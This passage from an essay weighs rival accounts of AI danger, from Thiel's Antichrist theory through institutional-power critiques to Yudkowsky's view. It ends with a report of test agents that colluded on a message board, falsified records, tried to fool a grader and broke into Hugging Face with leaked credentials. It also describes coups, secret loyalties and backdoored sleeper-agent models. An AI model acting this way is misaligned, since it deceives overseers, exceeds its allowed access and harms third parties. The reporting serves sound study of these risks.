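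Thiel draws on two works of fiction, a short tale of the Antichrist by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov (1900) and *Lord of the World* (1907) by Robert Hugh Benson, an English Catholic priest. In both, the Antichrist is a gifted and charming man who comes to rule the world. Thiel admires both works but thinks they share a plot hole, because neither writer explains why people submit to a man whose hypnotic speeches nobody can remember.

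Thiel thinks the hole can now be filled. Since 1945 people have lived with weapons that might end the world, which they could not have imagined in 1900. He thinks a sufficiently frightened public would accept a ruler who offered protection. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he said in San Francisco that "the Antichrist will come to power by talking about Armageddon non-stop". The ruler's slogan would be "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Thiel doesn't object to peace or safety, but he thinks promising them wins far more obedience now, when the alternative is the destruction of everything, than it would have in 1750.

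After Hiroshima, advocates of international control of atomic energy used the slogan "One world or none". Thiel regards this as a secular version of the question "Antichrist or Armageddon?" The slogan makes world government look like the only sane choice, while Thiel's question makes both options look bad, so people look for a third. He and Sam Wolfe give their answer in their First Things essay *Voyages to the End of the World*, which reads Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* as the secret history of a technocratic empire. They say a Christian should answer "neither" and pray for new miracles and new technologies.

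Thiel says people should worry about both dangers, but much more about the Antichrist. One reason is that nobody could check a world state's power or leave it, so he compares it to an East Germany with no escape. He also suspects its taxes would be high. He argues that it would have to monitor every keystroke everywhere to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. He also expects that it would halt growth, and that people fighting over a fixed amount of wealth would become nastier and more willing to accept tyranny. *EA as Antichrist*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of his views, adds that he sees AI as the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation.

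He also doubts that the world state would keep AI under control, and imagines a world government under which "somehow the AI still goes mad", just as Armageddon follows the Antichrist in the Bible. His last reason is that hardly anyone fears the Antichrist, while newspapers discuss Armageddon all the time.

That last reason is weak. A neglected danger may deserve more thought, but neglect doesn't make it bigger. People who warn of extinction haven't ignored tyranny, either. A permanent world tyranny would be a drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so it also counts as an existential risk. Bate notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose writing on global governance Thiel treats as a warning sign, has also warned about structures of government that a panic could lock in.

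The fear of nuclear war was an earlier test of Thiel's mechanism. Few fears have been as widespread or as reasonable, yet it did not produce a world state. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, and both countries built huge arsenals. Countries eventually created an inspection agency, but governments can expel its inspectors, as North Korea did. Fear of the bomb did make national governments more powerful and more secretive, so anyone who expects an emergency over AI probably has more reason to watch the American and Chinese governments than the United Nations.

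Thiel and Wolfe's second essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist", appeared in First Things on 13 July 2026, according to the National Catholic Reporter. It is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI. They argue that he believed he was living at the end of time and hinted at this for decades. In the extracts printed in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), they suggest that Benedict suspected Hans Küng, a liberal theologian and former colleague at Tübingen, of being the Antichrist. Küng wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic because he thought nations could not have peace without it. Harici's *Five minutes to doomsday* explains that Thiel and Wolfe object to his assumption that this world is all we have and that we must save it ourselves, which is why they can distrust people who plainly mean well. A reply from the Appia Institute, *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate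 of U.S. Catholicism* (2026), says that Thiel misunderstands Benedict, but we would learn little about AI even from a correct reading of Benedict.

### A theory that suits its author

The Antichrist of the 2026 essay is a kindly administrator who talks about safety and uses existential risk to justify sweeping authority. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that this figure looks like "everyone who wants to regulate Peter Thiel". Palantir depends on light oversight, and Thiel spent decades opposing regulators on economic grounds before he offered religious ones. Lichtenberg also thinks the theory closes the debate. In his lectures Thiel called Bostrom, the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, "legionnaires of the Antichrist", and it is hard to discuss whether a particular rule is well designed with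 someone who believes that.

Thiel's belief, like Amodei's, may be convenient and still be sincere and true. Lichtenberg accepts that Thiel may be sincere, since Thiel has thought about these questions for a long time. Lonsdale, Thiel's friend and colleague for almost twenty-five years, says in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* that Thiel's early bets on Facebook and Trump are a reason to listen to him. I don't expect skill at investing to carry over to prophecy. The theory is sometimes inconvenient for Thiel, which is better evidence of good faith. He called America "ground zero of the one-world state" as well as of the resistance to it, and he attacked its financial surveillance, although its government buys Palantir's software.

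In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Farrow (2026) thinks Thiel and Wolfe have given technology entrepreneurs the role of the katechon, the biblical "restrainer" that holds back the Antichrist. He doubts that the entrepreneurs have the prudence the role requires, and he notes separately how much public and private data Palantir is gathering. He also rejects the choice between Antichrist and Armageddon, saying that in the Bible the answer is "both" because Armageddon is the Antichrist's doing.

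Thiel doesn't apply his suspicion of emergencies evenly. Reason reports that he praised the CIA of the 1960s to 1980s and preferred an anti-communism under which "you could do some pretty bad stuff" because the communists were worse. He warns against this same reasoning, in which a terrible enemy excuses breaking the rules. His theory is also hard to refute. *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026) describes him as seeming to hedge in the last two Nashville lectures about who the Antichrist might be.

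### Covid, climate and the globalists

Most people who suspect governments of exploiting AI do not draw on Solovyov. In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, several writers compared the alarm about AI to the Covid pandemic. The Patriot Post's *AI Panic & COVID* (2026) called for "a pause on the AI panic". In *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, Strom (2026) saw "the COVID playbook", in which terrified people do things they would normally refuse. He thinks the AI companies want a cartel that is too big to fail, and that Democrats will give them one in exchange for control over what AI tells people about the world. But Democrats did not hold the White House, and the president who did was on Strom's side. Strom's greatest worry is that whoever controls AI could distort or erase history, a reasonable fear about concentrated power.

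Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, makes a calmer argument than his title suggests. He points out that Trump and Lina Khan, President Joe Biden's Federal Trade Commission chair, rarely agree, yet both say the authorities can use existing law against dangerous AI. Lind would modify those laws where necessary. He thinks advocates of a single new system of rules mistakenly treat AI as one technology, when it is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce and national security.

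Lind could be right even if nobody has bad motives. His approach should work for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, because medicine already has regulators. It seems less suited to agents that break out of a test, since that danger arises before anyone has sold the model for a particular use.

The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* complains that people want to trust AI to the same expert class that managed the financial crisis and Covid so poorly. This is a fair reason to want limits on the experts' powers. But Covid is a poor example of officials inventing a danger. Governments took extraordinary powers and sometimes used them badly, but the virus was real, and the World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Covid suggests that governments may overreach if AI turns out to be dangerous, but that doesn't mean AI is safe.

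The New American, a magazine of the John Birch Society, suspects a plan for world government. On 9 September, Kyrylenko (2026), in *The “Rogue AI” Scare*, asked whether the scare was a threat, hype or a "New Globalist Push". Five days later, Dragu (2026), in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, asked whether the warnings were "an excuse for global control". The society has campaigned against American membership of the United Nations since about 1959, so its suspicion is probably sincere. That history also makes the suspicion poor evidence about AI, because the society would have suspected a globalist plan whatever AI was like.

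The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* compares AI policy with climate policy. It argues that activists predict a catastrophe, insist that only government can prevent it, and keep demanding control after the predicted date has passed. It also notes that some of the same people are involved in both. Bill McKibben, whose 1989 book *The End of Nature* helped start the climate movement, signed the 2023 statement on AI extinction.

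The Dossier uses jobs to argue that the AI prophecy is failing too. It cites a report from Senator Bernie Sanders's committee that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, then counters it with research from the Yale Budget Lab that found mostly stability in the labor market. This is a fair criticism of anyone who says mass unemployment has already arrived, but it doesn't show what will happen over the whole decade, and it has no bearing on whether AI could cause human extinction.

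The climate record doesn't fit the pattern well either. In 2020, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 past model projections and found that 14 matched the observed warming once they allowed for actual emissions, though some activists did predict disasters by specific dates that never came. Fear of climate change also didn't produce a world authority. Each country sets its own target under the Paris Agreement, and Trump has twice decided to leave it. The Dossier's real objection seems to be to the remedy, and some people doubt a problem because they dislike the remedy, a tendency called solution aversion.

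### What Andreessen says the White House told him

Most of these accusations lack a witness, but Marc Andreessen claimed to be one in December 2024, a month after Trump's election, on Bari Weiss's podcast *Honestly*. He said he and his business partner Ben Horowitz had attended meetings with Biden's officials in Washington that May. According to Andreessen, the officials told them not to fund AI startups because the government would let only two or three large companies build AI, and would protect and control those companies.

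Andreessen said he objected that AI is mathematics, which anyone can learn. He said the officials answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. He called the meetings horrifying and said they persuaded him to endorse Trump.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, gave a different impression when Ezra Klein of the New York Times asked him about this in March 2025. Buchanan said that he had met Andreessen once and that Andreessen had raised concerns about startups and competition. He pointed to the administration's record, including a section on competition in Biden's executive order on AI. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, the Commerce Department also advised against restricting open models for the time being, which would be odd if the government had already decided to close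 the field.

Andreessen named no officials, and his firm makes money from startups that such a plan would have ruined. But Buchanan's answer was not a flat denial, and officials may say things in private that never reach a published policy. If Andreessen's account is accurate, some officials wanted the kind of control that critics fear, and that should worry people who trust governments with AI. It still wouldn't mean that those officials thought AI was harmless, since governments also try to control technology they consider dangerous, as the United States did when it kept the physics of the atomic bomb secret.

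### The view from China

Outside the United States, some people think American warnings about AI protect American leadership. In *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, an essay for the newsletter China Tech Bite, Zhou (2026) argues that the dispute over how fast to build AI hides a struggle over who gets to define danger. Zhou writes that Amodei's plan would let companies slow down while keeping their commercial advantages and America's technological lead, and that the companies would also help design the system meant to restrain them.

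Six days after Amodei's call, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate models. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work. Zhou objects that Accenture also earns money by helping clients deploy AI. Zhou also objects that a warning about humanity's future became an industry plan and a business deal within a week.

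Zhou is equally critical of the other side. On 10 September, shortly after his own company had reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, Huang hinted that others were "manufacturing a problem" to create demand for security products. Zhou argues that the public can only choose whether to believe these people when they speed up AI development or when they slow it down.

Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, places American alarm at Chinese AI in a longer history of measures against Chinese technology. That history runs from the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei, through Biden's export controls, to reports that the second Trump administration considered banning Chinese models. After a decade of such measures, Chinese readers have good reason to ask whether an American proposal for restraint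 is only about safety.

But fear of Chinese competition and fear of runaway AI often lead to opposite positions. A politician who mainly wants America to win has reason to play down loss of control, as Trump did when he said that slowing down would please China. He and Zhou disagree about who would benefit from a slowdown, which depends on its terms. China could catch up if only American companies slowed down, but an agreement that bound both countries might preserve America's lead. India had a similar complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons and asked all others to do without. The treaty did favor those five states, but the danger from nuclear weapons was also real.

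### From "could be abused" to "was invented"

Some people who fear AI do ask for drastic measures. In *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) argues that they have turned philosophical thought experiments into proposals for mass surveillance of researchers. Yudkowsky wants an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs (quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*), which governments could hardly enforce without knowing who was training what. One can reasonably think this policy too dangerous to try. But Yudkowsky asks for it openly and gives his fear as the reason, which fits poorly with the claim that the fear is a pretext.

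Governments have invented or badly exaggerated threats before. In August 1964 the Johnson administration told Congress that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American ships twice in the Gulf of Tonkin. The second attack almost certainly never happened, but Congress authorized the use of force within days. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have. In both cases the government itself raised the alarm and controlled most of the evidence.

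Academics, nonprofits and companies raised the alarm about AI, and the companies hold most of the evidence. In September 2026 President Trump could have used the danger to justify emergency powers, but he called it a hoax. A later president could still use it that way, and even a government that doesn't believe in runaway AI may add to its powers. In a post on 19 September, Trump promised not to hinder the industry, but he also wrote of an "AI Force" and an "AI Czar" and said the government would "watch over it, as it grows".

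## The view that powerful institutions are the main danger

Trump's "AI Force" would worry some people even if he is right that runaway AI is a hoax. They fear the elites who own AI or give it orders: company heads, military commanders and heads of government. An AI that does exactly what one of these people wants could be worse for everyone else than one that malfunctions.

Social critics came to this view by looking at what companies and governments already do with software, while some AI safety researchers reached it by considering what much more capable AI would let a few people do.

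### Fear of technology as fear of its owners

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave the best-known short version of this view in a 2021 interview with Ezra Klein. He said that most fears of technology are fears of "how capitalism will use technology against us" (reprinted in downes.ca's *Ted Chiang*). He asked Klein to imagine a world run like Denmark, with universal health care, free college and perhaps a basic income. He thought people there would worry much less about a new technology. Losing your job to a machine is more frightening if you would also lose your health insurance.

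Chiang had already applied this idea to superintelligence in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News. Musk had described an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the world with strawberry fields. Chiang replied that companies already behave like this, since they pursue growth and ignore its effects on others. He suspected that technology executives imagine a superintelligence as a ruthless company because that is the kind of company they know.

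He may be right about where the image comes from, but his comparison could also support the worry. A company consists of people who can refuse an order, quit or talk to a journalist, yet some companies still do great harm. Software with a badly chosen goal would have fewer of these checks. Chiang also argued, in a New Yorker article summarized in the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, that an "intelligence explosion", in which programs keep designing better versions of themselves, looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. This argument is about what AI can do, so he could be wrong about it even if he is right about capitalism.

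Klein (2023), in *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About*, extended Chiang's warning to governments. He wrote that some of the ways governments could use AI, or already have, "make the blood run cold". This correction was necessary because governments can be dangerous without capitalism. Soviet citizens, for example, had good reason to fear what their government would do with better surveillance.

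The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, makes the case against companies at length in *Artificial Power* (2025). It argues that large models need enormous amounts of data and computing power, which a few companies already had. In early 2023, newcomers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Stability AI seemed about to disrupt the market. Two years later, Microsoft was backing OpenAI, and Amazon and Google were backing Anthropic.

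AI Now thinks this concentration would matter even if the technology worked badly. One of its examples is MyCity, on which New York City spent millions of dollars. In 2024 reporters at The Markup found that its chatbot was telling employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. Putting such a chatbot between residents and officials makes a city harder to deal with, even though the chatbot works too badly to seize power.

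In 2025 the institute wrote that AI had no profitable uses and that none were on the horizon. Anthropic's revenue growth in 2026 and its record share sale make that part of its case look doubtful, though revenue is not profit. Commercial success makes the worry about concentration more serious, because a company with its own money depends less on anyone else's approval.

Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and runs the foundation behind the encrypted messenger Signal, described AI as a surveillance technology at a TechCrunch conference in September 2023. She argues that the companies that could build large models had the data and computers because they had spent years tracking people to sell advertisements. She also argues that their AI sorts and scores people, which produces more data about them.

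In March 2025 Whittaker extended the argument to AI agents. An agent that books concert tickets and messages your friends about them needs access to your browser, credit card, calendar and messages. Encryption protects a message on its way between two phones, but not from an agent on one of them that can read everything and send it to a company's servers. Whittaker has an interest here, because Signal offers its users privacy, but anyone can check what permissions an agent requests.

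Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII wrote about workers' rights during the industrial revolution, and that AI was another such revolution. ICLRS's *Building Babel or Rebuilding Jerusalem* (2026), a commentary from a center for law and religion, discusses his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, in which Leo warns that a more moral AI "is not enough if that morality is determined by a few". He wants people to name the new AI monopolies and communities to be able to make "choices and corrections" themselves instead of only reviewing decisions afterward. He also speaks of "disarming" AI, meaning freeing it from competition between countries and companies.

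His remark about morality is a challenge to AI companies that try to give their models good values. Even if a company's model always acts on the values it was given, someone still chose those values, and billions of users had no say in the choice.

### Seizing power without needing people

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. They wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that AI could replace the people who might refuse such orders. Their report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power.

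First, AI could replace the people whose cooperation rulers need. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police, tax collectors and clerks, and these people can disobey, work slowly or warn others. If AI systems do their work and obey only the person at the top, this check on the ruler disappears.

Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that all of them stay loyal is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 4 in 100,000. If AI does the work of 990 of them, the chance that the other ten stay loyal is about 90 percent. The true figures would be less extreme because real people influence one another. Refusal also doesn't always work. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the government replaced him and sent the army in anyway.

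The second way is through secret loyalties, where an AI appears to serve its official users but works for someone else when it matters. The head of an AI company might tell the systems that do its research to build such a loyalty into the next model, which could pass it on when helping to train its successor. Governments and armies might then buy the models without knowing whom they served.

A crude version of this is already possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior. But a trigger like this is much simpler than a loyalty that survives several generations of models and takes effect only at the right time.

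The third way is exclusive access. A company usually tests a new model internally before selling it, so its leaders can use abilities that nobody else has. That lead is short today, but it could become much longer if AI took over most AI research, because the company with the best model would also improve its models fastest. A few executives or officials could then have the best help in the world with hacking, weapons design and political strategy, and outsiders might not know about it.

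These dangers make one another worse. Exclusive access gives someone time to plant a secret loyalty, and the loyalty becomes far more useful once armies have replaced soldiers with machines. The scenarios require AI much better than the agents of 2026. A coup by machine would also need a great many machines, though perhaps not a whole army of them, since past coups have succeeded with a small force when the rest of the military stayed in its barracks.

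### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without anyone plotting a coup. They say economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. They think a more important reason, and one that is harder to notice, is that institutions have always needed people to do the work.

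In the economy, for example, about 60 percent of American national income has gone to labor for more than a century. Workers spend their wages, so companies make what workers want. If AI does most of the work, most of the income will go elsewhere unless governments redistribute it, and companies will have less reason to make things for people. Warning signs might come late. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete.

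Governments have extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. AI would reduce a government's dependence on its citizens more than oil does, because it could also replace police and clerks.

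They make the same argument about culture. A belief that badly harms the people who hold it tends to die out with them, which has limited how harmful beliefs could become. If AI systems produce and spread most ideas, a harmful idea can survive without healthy people to spread it.

The whole economy could move away from what people want even if every AI did what its owner asked and no owner was wicked. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that keeps people in charge may fear losing a war. Replacing greedy executives with kind ones would not change this, because the kind ones would face the same competitors.

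Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another can move the problem instead of solving it. If AI takes the jobs, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for their living, but the government would no longer depend on them for its revenue. This is awkward for Chiang, whose imaginary Denmark relies on a generous state. Denmark's voters have power over their government partly because they staff it and pay for it.

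Norway is a reason to be less pessimistic. It found oil in 1969 and has grown very rich on it, yet it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. Its institutions were strong before the oil, and they lasted. Pensioners are another example, since they do little paid work but governments court them because they vote. Neither example is a full test, because Norway still needs Norwegian workers and soldiers, and pensioners live among people whose labor the state needs.

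The forecast also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled while people were still better at half of all jobs, institutions would still need people. So although the direction the argument predicts is believable, it is weakest on timing and gives no way to tell how far along we are.

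The social critics and the safety researchers agree on more than they usually admit. Both think that an obedient AI can be dangerous, that power is safer when it depends on many people, and that surveillance removes a check on rulers. They disagree about how good the technology is. AI Now says the companies' power is "vastly inflated" and that their products often fail, while the coup scenarios depend on products that work extremely well. Evidence that AI is getting better therefore strengthens the researchers' case and weakens part of the critics', but it has little effect on AI Now's central complaint, which is about who makes the decisions.

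### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 two courts considered who may decide what a military AI will do. American defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in the fall of 2025 to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Governments have always needed many people's cooperation for warfare and mass surveillance, so the coup scenarios give the most reason to fear these two uses of AI.

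Amodei's reasons were partly practical. He told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop its limits on Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might spy or commit sabotage, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential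 to it.

Amodei refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander in chief, not to a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth applied the label and barred defense contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

The government had a serious argument, because voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president, and a company that makes missiles doesn't get to choose the targets. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But a buyer who dislikes the terms can go to another seller, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Anthropic's lawyer argued at a hearing in May that Hegseth had to try milder measures like this first, according to Bloomberg's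 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, had given it no proper chance to respond first, and had broken the law that Hegseth invoked. The government had at first relied on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery, but later backed away from it. The court found that Anthropic has no such access, can't technically enforce its own limits, and can't directly see how the military uses the model.

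Lin also pointed out that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic right after calling it a danger. She left the Pentagon free to buy AI from any supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as saying that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

A week later the government told the appeals court in Washington that Lin's ruling didn't affect the other case, since the two labels were separate actions under separate laws (summarized in MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026). On 25 September the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the military considered necessary (quoted in Huamani, *Federal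 court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and keep it out of defense work.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic fits the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the case was still open in November.

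The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the judges addressed different questions. Lin found that the government had no real grounds to think Anthropic would sabotage its model, while Katsas thought that weighing such a risk was the defense secretary's job. The risk he feared resembles the secret loyalties that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, since a company could shape a model's behavior in training without needing a back door later. That fear makes sense for any AI supplier, but there was little evidence that Anthropic in particular would do this, and Lin noted that the government's whole rationale fit into a four-page memorandum.

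People who distrust powerful institutions can find reasons in this case to distrust both the government and Anthropic. The government tried to cripple the company for refusing to help with automated killing and domestic surveillance. The case also showed that an army may come to rely on software whose behavior a private company shaped and whose workings nobody fully understands. If Hegseth was right that the other vendors had no objections, Anthropic's refusal could delay the uses it feared but not prevent them.

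### Targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The American military used Maven, a Palantir system that helps analysts find and choose targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The system grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that Google abandoned after employees, including Whittaker, protested.

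One strike hit a school in the southern city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

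Maven reportedly still ran Claude at the time because the government had given itself six months to stop using the model. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. His answer, which may sound evasive, fits Lin's finding that Anthropic can't directly see what the military does with its model.

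The public therefore doesn't know whether software proposed the school as a target, how old the information about the building was, who saw the warnings, or how long anyone reviewed the target before approving the strike. The pace of the strikes doesn't show how long each review took. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but a hundred reviewers working around the clock could spend more than two hours on each, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war.

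Militaries made such mistakes before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used an outdated map to locate a Yugoslav military office. If old data also caused the Minab strike, AI's main effect may have been to let the military act on that data much faster. That would support the institutional view fairly well. The reported explanations all involve people's decisions about how fast to go and what to check, and none involves a system that disobeyed. Nine months after the strike, the government had not told the public what went wrong.

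### If Denmark built it

Some people go further and think the danger would disappear if the bad institutions did. This is the hardest version of the view to defend. To test it, suppose Chiang's Denmark, with no shareholders, no rivals and no wish to dominate anyone, builds a very capable AI to cure diseases.

Its engineers would face the same technical problem as Anthropic's. They can't write a goal directly into a large model, so they reward it for behaving well and hope it learns the aim they had in mind. It may instead learn to do whatever scores well. The two can look identical in a test, and elections and free health care would not help the Danes tell them apart. AI agents have already acted against their instructions at companies that were testing them.

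Well-meaning public bodies have lost control of dangerous things before. In 1978 smallpox infected Janet Parker, a photographer who worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham's medical school. She died that September, the last person known to die of the disease. The laboratory was not run for profit, and its research was connected with the campaign to eradicate smallpox. Institutional pressure played a part, because the laboratory was due to close and its head was hurrying to finish his work. Less pressure would have made the accident less likely, but the virus would have been just as deadly.

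Defenders of the view could answer that a well-governed country wouldn't build an AI it couldn't control. This is their best reply, and it may be true. Competition is probably the main reason anyone would take such a risk, so better institutions could remove much of the danger. But the Danes would be holding back because the AI itself is dangerous, which the defenders deny. The Danes would also have to know in advance that they couldn't control it. If the defenders say that any institution that loses control must have been badly governed, they have made their claim true by definition.

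Chiang and AI Now could also respond by doubting that AI will ever be capable enough to escape anyone's control. If they are right about AI, good institutions would be sufficient, but we can't determine that from evidence about capitalism.

The danger would remain even if engineers learned to control AI perfectly, because a perfectly obedient AI is what someone planning a coup would want. An imperfectly obedient one might be even worse, since it could turn out to have aims of its own when it was already running the army. A usurper who replaces soldiers and officials with AI removes the people who could have stopped either the usurper or the AI.

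## The view that the danger lies in the AI itself

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that a superintelligence would end up with aims nobody chose. They conclude that if anyone builds one with methods like today's, everyone will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the problem that the engineers in Chiang's Denmark would face. Rewarding a model for good results doesn't reliably give it the aim behind those results, and no one can read the billions of numbers in the model to find out what it aims at. They compare training to evolution, which favored ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, but whose descendants invented artificial sweeteners, which provide sweetness with little or no energy.

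The argument next relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to seek the same things, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more computers, more money and nobody able to switch them off. A superintelligence might kill people without hating them, by using up what they need to live. People couldn't learn by trial and error, because they wouldn't survive their first mistake with a system that could defeat them.

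Yoshua Bengio is less certain that disaster would follow. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues trace the danger mainly to agency, which companies give AI by training it to pursue goals in the world. A system trained with rewards might find that the surest way to get a high reward is to take over the reward process and stop people from taking it back. Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict things without having goals. If he is right, companies could avoid much of the danger by building this kind of AI instead of the agents they now sell.

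Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty is hard to justify. An argument with four steps, each 90 percent likely, is only about 66 percent likely to hold. They think that many routes lead to the same disaster and that blocking one would not help much. Still, even a 6 percent chance of disaster would be alarming.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Before 2026, most of the evidence for this view came from thought experiments and staged tests. The attack on Hugging Face in July had a real victim, and outsiders have studied it closely. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's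 actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a string of data proving it had succeeded. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw offered no way in. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but those with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. On 8 July one agent set up a message board there, and about 1,200 agents eventually used it.

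Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could have submitted correct ones. They held back because a paper about ExploitGym had led them to expect that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They spent the following days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI did not have in place.

The agents divided up the work. Some tried to replace the target software with an easier version, others to falsify their own records, and others to interfere with the grading. Some ruined their chances at their own tasks to get information for the group, and "recruiters" pressed agents that were low on budget to volunteer for this. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained some falsified records, though the examples the investigators noticed were small tests.

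The agents turned to Hugging Face because it might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which could reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets and were soon running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90 percent quickly joined the attack, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* pointed out one agent that called the uploads malicious and did not take part.

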